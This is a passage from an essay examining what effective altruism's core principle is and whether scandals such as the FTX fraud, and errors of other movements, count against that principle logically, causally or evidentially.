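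These replies don't address one of deBoer's complaints, that the movement's culture rewards its most extreme members and that its way of recruiting people is "tailor-made" for producing self-dealing grifters. When readers tell him to ignore the weirdos, he answers that the weirdos will steer the movement. A better definition of effective altruism can't refute this, because it is a claim about how a community behaves. The evidence is mixed. MacAskill cites a 2017 survey in which 41% of members named extreme poverty as a top priority and only 16% named AI, so deBoer's description didn't fit the typical member then. But the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism now says that AI safety gets the most emphasis, which is roughly where deBoer expected the movement to go.

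### What an effective altruist has to believe

MacAskill's definition is the closest the movement has to an official one. He defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. He provisionally takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. This leaves out people who give extra weight to their compatriots and people who value art or biodiversity for its own sake. MacAskill didn't want to allow every idea of the good, because then a white supremacist could count as an effective altruist.

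The definition doesn't say that anyone should give, let alone how much. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted the definition to include no requirement to make sacrifices, and 12.5% wanted it to include one. Members seem to disagree with the leaders. In the 2017 survey, which 1,843 people answered, 56.5% saw effective altruism more as a duty and 37.7% more as an opportunity. MacAskill says he leaves duty out because people with very different moral views can then join in, and because Giving What We Can persuaded more people to pledge when it talked of an opportunity.

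These are good reasons if the aim is to recruit people, but defining effective altruism as a project makes it hard to say what it would mean for it to be wrong, because a project can be pointless or badly run but not false. MacAskill accepts that some objections, if they succeeded, would show that effective altruism has little or no place in our lives. But on his account, a moral view makes room for the project if it gives us some reason to promote the good and treats wellbeing as part of the good, and very few people deny either. *Clarifying the core of effective altruism* discusses another definition of this type, on which anyone who wants to contribute to the common good is making a mistake if they don't pursue the project. The paper finds it odd that this definition doesn't say what people morally should do.

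In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Helen Toner (2014) argues that effective altruism is a question about how a person can do as much good as possible with what she has, whereas feminists, secularists and libertarians offer answers. On this view, the movement's causes are only its best guesses, and members should want outsiders to persuade them that another cause is better. She would rather they didn't call themselves effective altruists, since this sounds like a claim to have succeeded.

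This is a healthy attitude, but people who choose a question have already assumed a lot. People who ask how to do the most good must think that goods as different as curing a child and freeing a hen can be compared. Someone who asks what she owes to the people her country has wronged starts from different assumptions and will look for different evidence. A commenter pointed out that the movement also has a method, which includes impartiality and a willingness to compare all options. Toner agreed, and said she had wanted to change how people think about effective altruism, not to define it formally.

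The philosopher Brian Berkey thinks a movement has to stand for more than this. Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, lists four commitments that effective altruists must accept:

- Other people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to help them.
- Everyone's interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- We should decide how to help on the basis of the best evidence we can get at a reasonable cost.
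- Well-off people are obliged to contribute something, whether or not they want to.

Some philosophers have tried to do without that obligation. Theron Pummer suggests that you may give nothing, but if you give, it is wrong to choose a much worse option when a better one would cost you no more and all else is equal. Berkey answers that this would apply only to donors who don't care where their money goes, such as people who give because of a well-made television advertisement. If you may spend all your spare money on your golf game because you care about golf, you may also give it to the opera because you care about opera. Effective altruists would then have no grounds for criticizing either choice, although they often criticize both.

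Berkey sets a minimum for giving, though he doesn't say exactly how much people must give. A multimillionaire who gives away 0.1% of her income can't plausibly call herself an effective altruist, however well she chooses the charity. On an income of $5 million, she would give $5,000 a year, enough to save a life at Singer's figure of about $4,100. She would do more good than most donors and still not qualify, because she hasn't made equal concern for others a serious part of how she lives.

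His list also shows which floors of Alexander's tower people can safely remove. Berkey argues that effective altruists can reject the case for preventing human extinction, because much of it depends on whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence, which the four commitments don't settle. But given the evidence that animals suffer, he thinks the commitments allow us to count their suffering at most modestly less than ours, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could accept the commitments without finding factory farming seriously wrong. If he is right, a person who is certain that farm animals hardly matter has a reason to doubt the foundation. Alexander also lets people stay on the lowest floor while helping only their own compatriots, but neither Berkey nor MacAskill would call them effective altruists.

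### Promoting ideas without vouching for people

Andy Masley, who helped build effective altruism's network in Washington, DC, wants to separate the movement's ideas from its members much more sharply. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Masley (2026) says he can talk for hours about markets or the philosopher W. V. Quine without promising that other people who like them are professional or safe to be around. He treats effective altruism the same way and never assumes that someone is trustworthy because they are interested in it. He worries that people who found the ideas useful now keep quiet because they think praising the ideas would mean defending everything done in their name.

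Masley is right that believing an idea doesn't oblige anyone to defend the other people who believe it. But while someone can accept Quine's arguments just by reading them, a donor who accepts the case for effective giving can't count bednets in Malawi herself. She has to rely on researchers and charity staff, and often on their judgement as well as their figures, so their character matters to her even if it has no bearing on whether she should help strangers.

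Masley also doubts that the usual slogan describes what he is promoting. He sees no need for more books or blog posts claiming that effective altruism is just about "doing the most good", an idea he considers philosophically contentious. He values a cluster of ideas about ethics, minds, evolution, economics and history, which he admits looks "completely insane" to people who see only its strange conclusions. He therefore agrees with deBoer that the interesting content lies beyond the slogan, and disagrees only about whether that content is any good. His view also makes Alexander's advice to go down a floor less attractive, because a person who goes all the way down keeps the duty to give but loses most of what Masley is trying to share.

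### When every criticism becomes advice

Defenders who can always retreat to a safer claim may never lose an argument. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also writes about how science works, calls one form of this "EA judo". Nielsen (2022) describes critics who say that bednets are the wrong thing to fund, or that effective altruists neglect science and social justice because these are hard to measure. An effective altruist can reply that these critics are also trying to work out how to do the most good, and so have joined the project. Nielsen estimates that at least half of the outside criticism he has heard is of this kind. He considers openness to such criticism one of the movement's most attractive features, because members can use it to improve their answers, much as scientists do.

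MacAskill draws this distinction in response to the complaint that effective altruists ignore systemic change. If campaigning for an international ban on buying natural resources from dictatorships would do more good than anything they now support, he writes, that is "an in-house dispute". He is right about critics who are only proposing a better project. But Berkey points out that others object to the terms on which effective altruists would support political reform. They want a commitment to changing institutions that doesn't depend on a new calculation each time, so offering to include their campaign in the calculation doesn't answer their objection.

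*Against ‘Effective Altruism’* raises an objection that is even harder for the movement to accommodate. It objects to effective altruists telling people to treat who is helped as irrelevant and to set aside their passions and particular attachments. A better list of charities wouldn't answer this objection, because anyone who draws up such a list has already set those attachments aside.

Alexander puts this more bluntly in his essay on the tower, which contains an imaginary dialogue where he answers each criticism by asking whether the critic gives 10% of her income. She finally accuses him of hiding a flawed community behind the idea of altruism itself. He replies, "You caught me", and asks her again. The question is worth her considering, but her answer has no bearing on whether she is right, since someone who gives nothing to charity can still spot a fraud.

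Nielsen thinks judo becomes suspicious when people need it too often. Communists have said that failed experiments weren't true communism, and libertarians have said that they weren't a true free market. Sometimes they have a point, but if the failures continue, something is probably wrong with the principles. He quotes an online exchange in which one person says that "bad EAs get caught in a misery trap", and another answers that this is a flaw of those people, not of effective altruism. Nielsen argues that a movement with too many problems in practice doesn't really work in principle either. He doesn't say how many problems are too many. His argument works better against a method for running organisations than against the claim that a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's, which could be true even if every organisation that acted on it failed.

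Defenders who fall back on the movement's core principle when its conclusions or members are criticised should also stop crediting that principle with the movement's successes. If Bankman-Fried's fraud doesn't count against the principle because the principle didn't require it, then the 340,000 saved lives that Singer mentions don't count in its favour merely because people who accept it paid for bednets. A defender may answer that the principle led people to look for charities like those that supply bednets. That is a fair reply, but critics can then ask whether the principle also led people towards the fraud.

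One way to tell whether a movement's stated core is sincere or just a position to retreat to under criticism is to ask what it rules out and what it requires people to give up. If it rules out nothing, nobody can ever act against it, and its defenders can disown any failure. Anyone can profess a core that requires no sacrifice without changing how they live. The proposed cores differ widely on this test.

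| Proposed core | What it forbids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest floor of Alexander's tower | Giving nothing, or only on impulse | Some regular share of time or money |
| MacAskill's two projects | Counting compatriots for more when working out what does most good | No minimum |
| Toner's question | Clinging to a cause when the evidence favours another | Time and a willingness to change course |
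| Berkey's four commitments | Giving nothing, or giving only to fellow citizens when gifts abroad would do far more good | A significant sacrifice by well-off people |

A billionaire who researches charities for an afternoon and gives $100 to the best one has carried out both of MacAskill's projects. *Effective altruism*, an encyclopedia entry he wrote with Pummer, is stricter in one respect. It defines the project as trying to do the most good "without violating any side‐constraints", which are moral limits on what we may do even for a good end. A donor who steals in order to give would violate this definition, so effective altruists could condemn him without inventing an excuse. But the definition doesn't specify these limits, so someone who sees nothing wrong with lying to investors could believe he was following it.

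The principle that people should use a considered share of their resources to help others, and use it where it helps most, rules out spending everything on oneself. It also rules out giving the whole share to a favourite cause that does much less good than another. But it could still require very little, since Berkey's multimillionaire could consider the matter carefully and settle on 0.1%. The principle therefore needs at least a rough minimum share. With a minimum, people can reject it for reasons that have nothing to do with AI or Bankman-Fried. One such reason is the White House memo's complaint about putting "foreigners over citizens", and recommending a better charity wouldn't answer it.

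## When a movement's errors count against its principles

People who put fellow citizens first can reject effective altruism's core principle without knowing anything about its supporters, but many critics argue against the principle by pointing to its supporters. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023) in *In defence of effective altruism*, thinks the worst form of this argument is "someone bad asserts p, therefore p is bad". In his case, p was the claim that people who want to help the poor should give them what they most need, which is usually money. Bankman-Fried's crimes have no bearing on whether a poor family would spend a cash grant on things it needs, such as school fees or a sewing machine.

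The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin while ignoring the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire, when he dreamt of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was poor evidence for the ring, but later experiments confirmed it.

Origins do matter when listeners have to rely on the speaker. Quiggin accepts ad hominem arguments against someone who presents evidence on a factual question, because listeners then need to ask whether they are getting all the facts or only the convenient ones. A movement's mistakes can also tell us what its principle leads people to do. So an error can count against a principle in at least three ways:

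- **Logical:** the principle requires the wrong act.
- **Causal:** believing the principle makes people more likely to act wrongly, even if it doesn't require them to.
- **Evidential:** the error shows that the people or methods behind the principle are unreliable.

A critic who succeeds by the logical route shows that the principle is false. One who succeeds by the causal route shows only that it is dangerous to spread, and one who succeeds by the evidential route shows only that people have less reason to believe it than they thought.

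### When the principle requires the wrong act

Suppose the treasurer of a pension fund can secretly move $4.1 million to a malaria charity. At Singer's figure of about $4,100 per life, the money would save about 1,000 people, and the fund's 40,000 members would lose about $100 each. If only these effects count, the principle that people must always bring about the best outcome, by any means, implies that the treasurer should take the money. If taking it is wrong, that principle is false. The core principle of effective altruism doesn't have this implication, because it concerns what people do with their own resources.

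The argument that a principle is false because it would permit a treasurer's theft works only on people who are more certain that the theft is wrong than that the principle is true. The theft can be imaginary, because the argument depends only on what the principle implies. A real scandal brings the argument publicity but doesn't strengthen it.

The philosopher Alice Crary published *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* in 2021, more than a year before FTX collapsed. She grants that many effective altruists are sincere but still calls the movement "a straightforward example of moral corruption", because she thinks its talk of doing the "most good" is confused. She also argues that the movement owes its success mainly to its compatibility with institutions responsible for some of the harms it addresses. That might explain why rich people like the principle, but it doesn't make the principle false,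 so her case depends on her criticism of the theory.

If a principle forbids what its supporter did, the act alone does not logically refute the principle. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asks why anyone should judge a moral theory by people who fail to live up to it. It then asks what follows if people who hold the theory fail too often.

### Harmful to believe but still true

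The philosopher Eric Schliesser, quoted in Daily Nous, asks utilitarians, who think people should produce the greatest total wellbeing, whether their movement's errors count against its principles. He connects their theory with coercive eugenics and imperialism, though he notes that Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, rejected imperialism. A similar essay, Crooked Timber's *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (2022), calls utilitarianism "a beautiful, systematic theory" but complains that utilitarians refuse to conduct systematic post-mortems after moral and political disasters. It points out that Socrates was executed partly because of his supposed effect on his students, so philosophers can hardly disclaim responsibility for the consequences of their teaching.

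Such a post-mortem could show that utilitarianism is dangerous, but showing that it is false would take a further argument. Derek Parfit (1984) explains why in *Reasons and Persons*, where he discusses consequentialism in a broad form. He calls people who are always disposed to make outcomes as good as possible "pure do-gooders", and thinks that if everyone became one, the outcome would probably be worse, even if they always chose the best act available to them. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these.

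They would also deceive themselves, because someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. Parfit concludes that it would be better if people were strongly disposed not to kill, even when they believe that killing would improve the outcome. He makes the same claim, less strongly, about deception and coercion.

A principle is indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aim less well by trying to achieve it. But consequentialism implies that people should have whatever motives lead to the best outcomes, so if pure do-gooders do harm, nobody should become one by the theory's own standard. Parfit compares this to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, his death doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

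He also imagines a Satan who makes belief in the best moral theory backfire, whatever that theory is. If the theory forbids deceiving people, Satan makes its believers more deceitful. People would then do better not to believe the theory, but it would still be the best one.

This defence doesn't cover harm that people cause by successfully doing what a theory requires. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, gives the standard example. Two prisoners each follow the theory that one should make one's own life go as well as possible. Each serves one year if both stay silent and seven if both inform. If only one informs, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve seven years instead of one. Parfit thinks this kind of direct self-defeat might refute a theory, but Fullhart argues that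 even this is no reason to reject one.

Parfit's distinction also depends on what morality is. If moral theories are true or false regardless of what we believe, Satan can't change which one is true. But some philosophers think that people invent morality, or that a moral theory must be one that everyone can openly accept. They could reasonably consider a theory seriously defective if believing it does harm. Parfit leaves open which of these views is right.

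### Karnofsky on the perils of maximizing

A movement has to care about the effects of believing its principle, even if the principle is true, because it spends money persuading people to believe it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, criticized effective altruism on these grounds two months before FTX collapsed. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) writes that he used to think critics should concentrate on the community because the core ideas were "just solid", but had since changed his mind.

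His reason is that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximize the good, but they can't define or measure it reliably, and they disagree about what it is. Some who focus on the far future think the more people it contains the better, while others think something close to the opposite. If both groups maximized without restraint, they would have to treat each other as enemies.

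Karnofsky worries more about honesty. If 80% of the movement's utilitarians concluded that their theory supports honesty and keeping promises, and 20% concluded that it doesn't, he thinks the result would be an unusually dishonest community. If an organisation picked five of these people at random to handle its money, the chance that at least one didn't favour honesty would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. He adds that honest behaviour works better where it is common, so the 20% might also change how the other 80% behave.

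He expects strict maximizers to be bad friends as well. In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk illustrates this with a story he suspects is exaggerated or made up. An Oxford student lent her toaster to a classmate who championed effective altruism. After months of reminders, she found it in his apartment, covered in mould, and he explained that he could do more good by working on his thesis than by returning or cleaning it. Mounk thinks people talk themselves into such things by combining two flattering beliefs, that their movement will change the course of history and that they are important to the movement. He finds the same combination in Marxism. *Managing risks while trying to do good* observes that we frequently give people status for trying to do good before we have seen all the consequences.

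Karnofsky believes that most effective altruists avoid these faults and have unusually high integrity, but "more despite utilitarianism than because of it". In his view, they take a job with an unusual mission, give an unusual amount, and otherwise behave much as they would have anyway. A commenter on his essay objected that the strongest pressures on members already favour moderation, since members want to be liked, to live normal lives and not to embarrass the movement.

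That is probably true of most members, but Karnofsky's argument holds even if only a minority are exceptions, and a single person with enough power can do great damage. After FTX collapsed, Toby Ord warned in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people of bad character who scale up their impact can do massive harm.

Karnofsky criticizes maximizing as a message that effective altruists want to spread widely, because spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve. This is his answer to the objection that a competent maximizer would avoid any bad results of maximizing. It applies Parfit's point to recruitment, and it gives effective altruists a reason to change what they teach even if their beliefs stay the same.

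### Firm rules and mere means

The obvious change is to teach firm rules against fraud and harm, and someone who judges acts by their outcomes can support them. An essay at Econlib compares fraud with censorship. A government that vetted every news article would probably block a few that society would be better off without, but nobody trusts a government to block only those, so a blanket guarantee of press freedom does more good. A law that allowed fraud whenever the fraudster's beneficiaries gained more than the victims lost would have the same weakness, because somebody would have to judge each case.

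Suppose 100 executives each become convinced that committing a secret fraud would do more good than harm, but only five are right. If each good fraud does 10 units of good and each bad one does 10 units of harm, the frauds do 50 units of good and 950 of harm in total. An executive who knows this and can't tell whether she is one of the five should not commit the fraud, even though she calculates that it would do more good than harm.

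Such a rule may be weak in people who see it only as a means. Even Parfit, who wants people to be strongly disposed not to kill, thinks this disposition should give way when they believe that killing would make the outcome very much better. If an executive thinks her project might save humanity, she could conclude that a successful fraud would do 200 units of good instead of 10. Five successes would be worth 1,000 units, which is more than the 950 units of harm, so the calculation that supported the rule now supports breaking it. She has probably made a mistake, because the more important her cause is, the more harm she does by discrediting it, but she would be relying on her own calculation.

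Parfit points out that a mere means can matter a great deal. A man who clings to a rock to escape death uses the rock only as a means, but he still holds it tightly. This is true, but he will let go as soon as he thinks he has found a better hold.

Another option is for people to make themselves believe that stealing is wrong in itself. Parfit warns that if everyone forgot why they had adopted their moral beliefs, nobody would revise them when circumstances changed. In *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*, Wiland (2008) argues that choosing better dispositions may not help, because whatever makes people bad at choosing the best act can also make them bad at choosing the best disposition. An executive who deceives herself about whether a fraud would pay can also deceive herself about how honest she needs to be. Wiland concludes in the abstract that consequentialists can't simply borrow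 the decision procedures of people who reject their theory.

The practical answer for a movement is to have outsiders enforce its rules. An outside auditor will find missing money whether the executive values honesty for its own sake or only because it is useful. But outsiders can check an organisation's accounts much more easily than its forecasts.

### When an error shows bad judgement

The Future Fund gave away FTX money, much of it to prevent existential risks, which are dangers to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. In *A simple point about existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen noted that hardly anyone connected with the fund saw the danger to the fund itself, although they could not have been closer to it. He therefore doubted that they could predict risks to far more complex and distant systems, and said he would rather invest in talent and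 good institutions.

How much the failure to foresee FTX's collapse counts against effective altruists depends on who else missed the danger. Professional investors had put their clients' money into FTX, so missing the fraud shows that the fund's staff were no better than other people at spotting fraud, not that they were worse. Someone can also be good at modelling pandemics and bad at judging a donor's honesty. But effective altruists ask others to trust their forecasts because they claim to think about risk unusually well. Cowen has found a case where they didn't, so people who relied on that claim should rely on it less.

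This lowers confidence in applied conclusions that depend on the forecasters' judgement, such as an estimate of how much one grant reduces the chance of a pandemic. It hardly affects Singer's argument about the drowning child, unless a reader accepted that argument mainly because clever people in the movement did, in which case she needs to examine it for herself.

### How much one scandal should change a mind

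Suppose a woman is 80% sure that people who accept the core principle do more good than harm overall. She thinks a movement built on it has a 2% chance of a huge scandal if she is right and a 5% chance if she is wrong. She has no data for these figures and made them all up. Suppose the movement then has such a scandal.

To see what she should now believe, we can imagine 1,000 such movements. In 800 of them the principle does good, and 2% of these, or 16, have a scandal. In the other 200 it does not, and 5% of these, or 10, have a scandal. That makes 26 movements with a scandal, and the principle does good in 16 of them. Her confidence should fall from 80% to about 62%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

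0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.026 ≈ 0.62

The size of the fall in her confidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 2.5 to 1, and not on how shocking the scandal is. If she thought large frauds were nearly as common in beneficial movements, at 4% against 5%, her confidence would fall only to 76%. If the chances were 2% and 20%, it would fall to 29%. A second scandal with the original chances would lower it from 62% to 39%, provided it had separate causes. A second revelation about the same fraudster would lower it little further.

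Scandals are also only part of the evidence she has to count. If there had been none, her confidence would have risen from 80% to just 80.5%, because she expected that either way. She would learn much more from finding out how many lives the movement's charities save.

Now suppose she is also 95% sure that distant suffering matters. A financier is no more likely to steal in a world where distant suffering matters than in one where it doesn't. His beliefs about it may affect what he does, but whether those beliefs are true makes no difference. The chance of the scandal is therefore the same in both cases, 2.6% on her figures:

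0.95 × 0.026 / (0.95 × 0.026 + 0.05 × 0.026) = 0.95

Her confidence stays at 95%. The scandal can give her good reason to worry about the movement without giving her any reason to care less about people abroad.

### Four movements and their errors

We can try the three routes on older movements whose results we know. In May 1856 the American abolitionist John Brown and his followers took five pro-slavery settlers from their homes in Kansas and killed them with swords. His belief that slavery was monstrous surely made the killings more likely, so the causal route applies. But the principle that nobody may own another person doesn't require murder, and William Lloyd Garrison, one of the movement's leaders, drew pacifist conclusions from it. The killings gave abolitionists reason to watch men like Brown, but not to think better of slavery.

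Some leaders of the American campaign for women's suffrage were openly racist. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed the Fifteenth Amendment, which gave black men the vote before any women had it nationally. In 1903 a speaker at the national suffrage association's convention in New Orleans argued that votes for women would secure white supremacy. Their own principle, that people who live under the law should have a say in making it, applied to black citizens too, so other suffragists could use it to show that their leaders were wrong. The racism discredited the leaders' judgement about whose rights could wait, rather than the principle.

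Population control fares much worse. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Many officials and Western donors shared his alarm and wanted birth rates to fall quickly. India's government sterilized more than eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under threat of losing pay, housing or other benefits.

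All three routes apply here. The principle that a government must meet a birth target by any means requires coercion when too few people volunteer. Quotas gave local officials a reason to sterilize people without their consent. Famines in the 1970s killed far fewer people than Ehrlich had predicted, which cast doubt on the methods behind the alarm. A narrower principle, that people should be able to get contraception if they want it, survived these failures because it rules out forced sterilization.

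People say that an idea has never truly been tried most often about communism. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's government forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain, and more than five million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Lenin's plan was for a single party to take power, abolish private ownership and suppress its rivals. That left nobody able to stop a leader who went wrong, even one who betrayed communism, as defenders can say Stalin did. China's communists followed a similar plan under different leaders, and tens of millions died in the famine of 1959–61. When people in different countries carry out the same plan and fail in similar ways, the plan explains the failures better than the leaders' personalities do. These failures don't refute the communists' complaint that factory owners treated workers unfairly.

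The excuse that an idea has not really been tried is sometimes sound. Opponents of women's suffrage predicted that it would ruin family life, and until New Zealand adopted it in 1893, supporters could fairly answer that no self-governing country had tried it. In 1794 a monarchist could have cited the Terror in France as proof that large republics end in bloodshed, and he would have been wrong. Defenders can fairly use the excuse if they can say what a real trial would involve and how it would avoid what went wrong before. A commenter on Quiggin's essay doubts that effective altruists can do this. Much like deBoer, the commenter thinks that without the members they disown, effective altruists would have only ordinary advice to offer.

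We made these comparisons already knowing which movements we approved of, which weakens them. Someone who already opposes both slavery and dictatorship can easily call John Brown an aberration and Stalin a logical result. People who lived through the events had to judge without this help, often while deciding whether to join.

### What one more unit of support would do

In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Scott Alexander proposes a test for deciding when a movement's errors count against its principles. He had argued that people should judge effective altruism by the hundreds of thousands of lives it has saved, and then wondered whether he was a hypocrite. He thinks anti-racists have achieved even more, including freeing the slaves, yet he mostly criticizes their modern successors for comparatively small failures, such as academics unfairly losing their standing.

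One solution is to have no opinion about movements and judge each proposal separately. Alexander thinks this is correct but incomplete, because big movements bring about most change and people have to choose which ones to strengthen. He suggests asking what a movement would do with one more unit of power. Someone who opposes today's anti-racist activists believes that giving them more power won't free any more slaves and will only lead to more unfair punishments.

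Judging a movement by what additional support would do can reverse a verdict based on its whole record. Another supporter of abolition in 1850 helped to end slavery. But whatever good family planning had done before 1976, another dollar for India's sterilization drive that year helped officials meet their quotas. This test also prevents effective altruists from relying on past successes alone. The 340,000 lives in Singer's figure matter to a new donor only as evidence of what her gift would do.

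Alexander thinks they are good evidence. He writes that the world's problems are so large that an extra bednet does almost as much good as one did in 2013. He thinks an extra AI safety researcher is worth less than in 2013 because others have joined the field, though there were still at most about a thousand of them when he wrote this in 2023.

The test doesn't show whether a principle is true, and it relies on forecasts, which Cowen has given people reason to distrust. Alexander admits that he doesn't know exactly what a unit of support for effective altruism would be, and that the answer changes depending on whether the support broadens the movement or makes its true believers more intense. That difference matters a great deal if Karnofsky is right. A nurse who starts giving 10% of her salary to a malaria charity pays for bednets and adds very little risk. A speech that persuades a rich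 and powerful member to commit himself completely might bring in more money than a thousand nurses, but it also adds the danger that he will stop restraining himself from lying.

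## What effective altruism's own errors show

Sam Bankman-Fried became a rich and powerful member of this kind, and his fraud is the movement's best-known error. Its other errors were smaller, but some are more closely connected to its ideas.

### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Émile Torres is a philosopher who once worked on existential risk and now calls effective altruism a dangerous cult. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, begins the story in 2012, when William MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student, and persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then made a fortune in cryptocurrency through FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research. By September 2022 his Future Fund had committed about $160 million to causes the movement favoured, and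 MacAskill was advising it.

FTX went bankrupt that November. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda use money customers had deposited with the exchange. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) calls this an $8 billion fraud. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, the legal body that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

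Time magazine reported in March 2023 that people who quit Alameda in 2018 had warned MacAskill and other leaders of the movement that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless, though none of them had expected a fraud like this one. Effective Ventures later hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made*, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. This finding answers the most serious accusation, but leaders could still have ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's character without knowing that he was stealing.

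They also helped make him look trustworthy. 80,000 Hours presented him as an example on its website, and admirers described a billionaire who lived simply. But he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse, as Torres points out. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of deliberately lying about this. They may only have repeated a flattering story without checking it, but that still reflects badly on a movement that prides itself on checking charities.

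When FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that the movement had stressed honesty for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he must have thought he was above such rules. This puts the blame on one man, but an idea popular in the movement probably encouraged him to take risks.

A person who wants money for herself has little reason to risk her first billion dollars for a second, because the first is already enough. A donor's second billion buys nearly as many bednets as the first, so it seems altruists should accept gambles that a selfish billionaire would refuse. Bankman-Fried took this reasoning to an extreme. In March 2022, Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would, after some quibbles about the set-up. After ten rounds, the expected value is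 1.02^10, or about 1.22, times its starting value, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840.

The argument for taking more risk also leaves out the harm a loss does to other charities. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of doubling his $1 billion and a 40% chance of losing it all. On average he gains $200 million. But if losing it would also cost other charities $500 million, because the public would stop trusting anyone connected with him, the average gain for him and the other charities combined is 0.6 × $1 billion − 0.4 × $1.5 billion = 0. Bankman-Fried was also gambling with his customers' money, which this argument doesn't justify.

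At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into his utilitarianism. Her testimony is the best evidence that his beliefs made the crime more likely, though the jury had reason to be careful with it because she was an accomplice cooperating with prosecutors. But Alex Mashinsky of the crypto lender Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform Labs, who had no connection with effective altruism, also pleaded guilty to large frauds from the same period. Fraud was common in crypto, so the movement's ideas were at most one cause among several.

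The affair discredits the applied conclusions that altruists should be almost indifferent to financial risk and that they should earn to give in whatever business pays most. It also shows that the community was bad at judging a donor it was eager to trust, but it is not a reason to reject the core principle.

### Concealment for a good cause

Ellison pleaded guilty and served a prison sentence. In July 2026 she started work under the name "Carol" at Manifund, the funder that had paid for David Thorstad's critical blog. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol 2026) revealed her identity on 11 September. Austin Chen, who hired her, writes that he believes in redemption and that she has worked to repay FTX's creditors. She had also built a tool for Manifund that found several wrongly recorded transactions. Chen had lost out when FTX collapsed, but he felt indebted to the Future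 Fund, which had paid for the retreat that drew him into the movement.

Many effective altruists were furious about the hiring. Cate Hall commented that it showed "truly terrible judgment" and would damage other organisations' reputations as well as Manifund's. Another commenter complained that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had considered anyone else for the job. Members disagree so strongly about the hiring that it is hard to call it the movement's error. The core principle also doesn't settle whether to employ someone who has served her sentence.

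The false name is harder to defend. For about two months, users of a platform that handles donations dealt with a convicted fraudster without knowing it. Chen apologizes for a "minor deception" but still thinks it was justified, because famous people often work under other names. Some of those users would probably have taken their money elsewhere if they had known, and he denied them that choice.

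In 2007 GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted it on blogs and forums without disclosing that they ran it. On the forum MetaFilter, Karnofsky asked for advice about charities under one name and recommended GiveWell under another. Users discovered this, and GiveWell's board demoted him and fined him $5,000. In 2016 staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were struggling to fill a large conference, so they invented deadlines and sent emails in the names of people who had not vetted the contents. The centre now calls these messages dishonest.

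Businesses and charities often use tricks like these, and three cases in nineteen years are too few to show that effective altruists deceive people more than others do. But in each case the people responsible could tell themselves that a good cause would gain more than anyone lost, the temptation Karnofsky later warned about. GiveWell's deception was especially foolish because an organisation that recommends charities is useful only if donors can believe it.

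### Weak oversight and a slanted introduction

Most of the errors the Centre for Effective Altruism lists are ordinary management failures. It had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, and its board often gave new leaders too little guidance. At the start of 2019 it had 20 staff and about a dozen large projects, including conferences, an online forum and several grant programmes. For one of these, EA Grants, it kept such poor records and paid so slowly that some recipients got into financial difficulty.

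The Centre for Effective Altruism also handled complaints badly. In 2021 members of its community health team learned that Owen Cotton-Barratt, a prominent figure in the movement, had behaved in ways that made some women uncomfortable. The team spoke to him and some of his colleagues, a response the centre now considers inadequate. Effective Ventures later had an outside law firm investigate. Churches, universities and political parties have made similar and often much worse mistakes, and these cases are almost no evidence about whether people should help strangers.

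Two of the other failures are more embarrassing for this movement. EA Grants promised several times to publish an assessment of what its grants had achieved, and never did. The EA Funds team lowered its standard for success after seeing the results. Students for High-Impact Charity, by contrast, set a standard for its school workshops and closed them when they fell short. Effective altruists expect this discipline from the charities they assess, so the centre's staff broke the movement's own rules.

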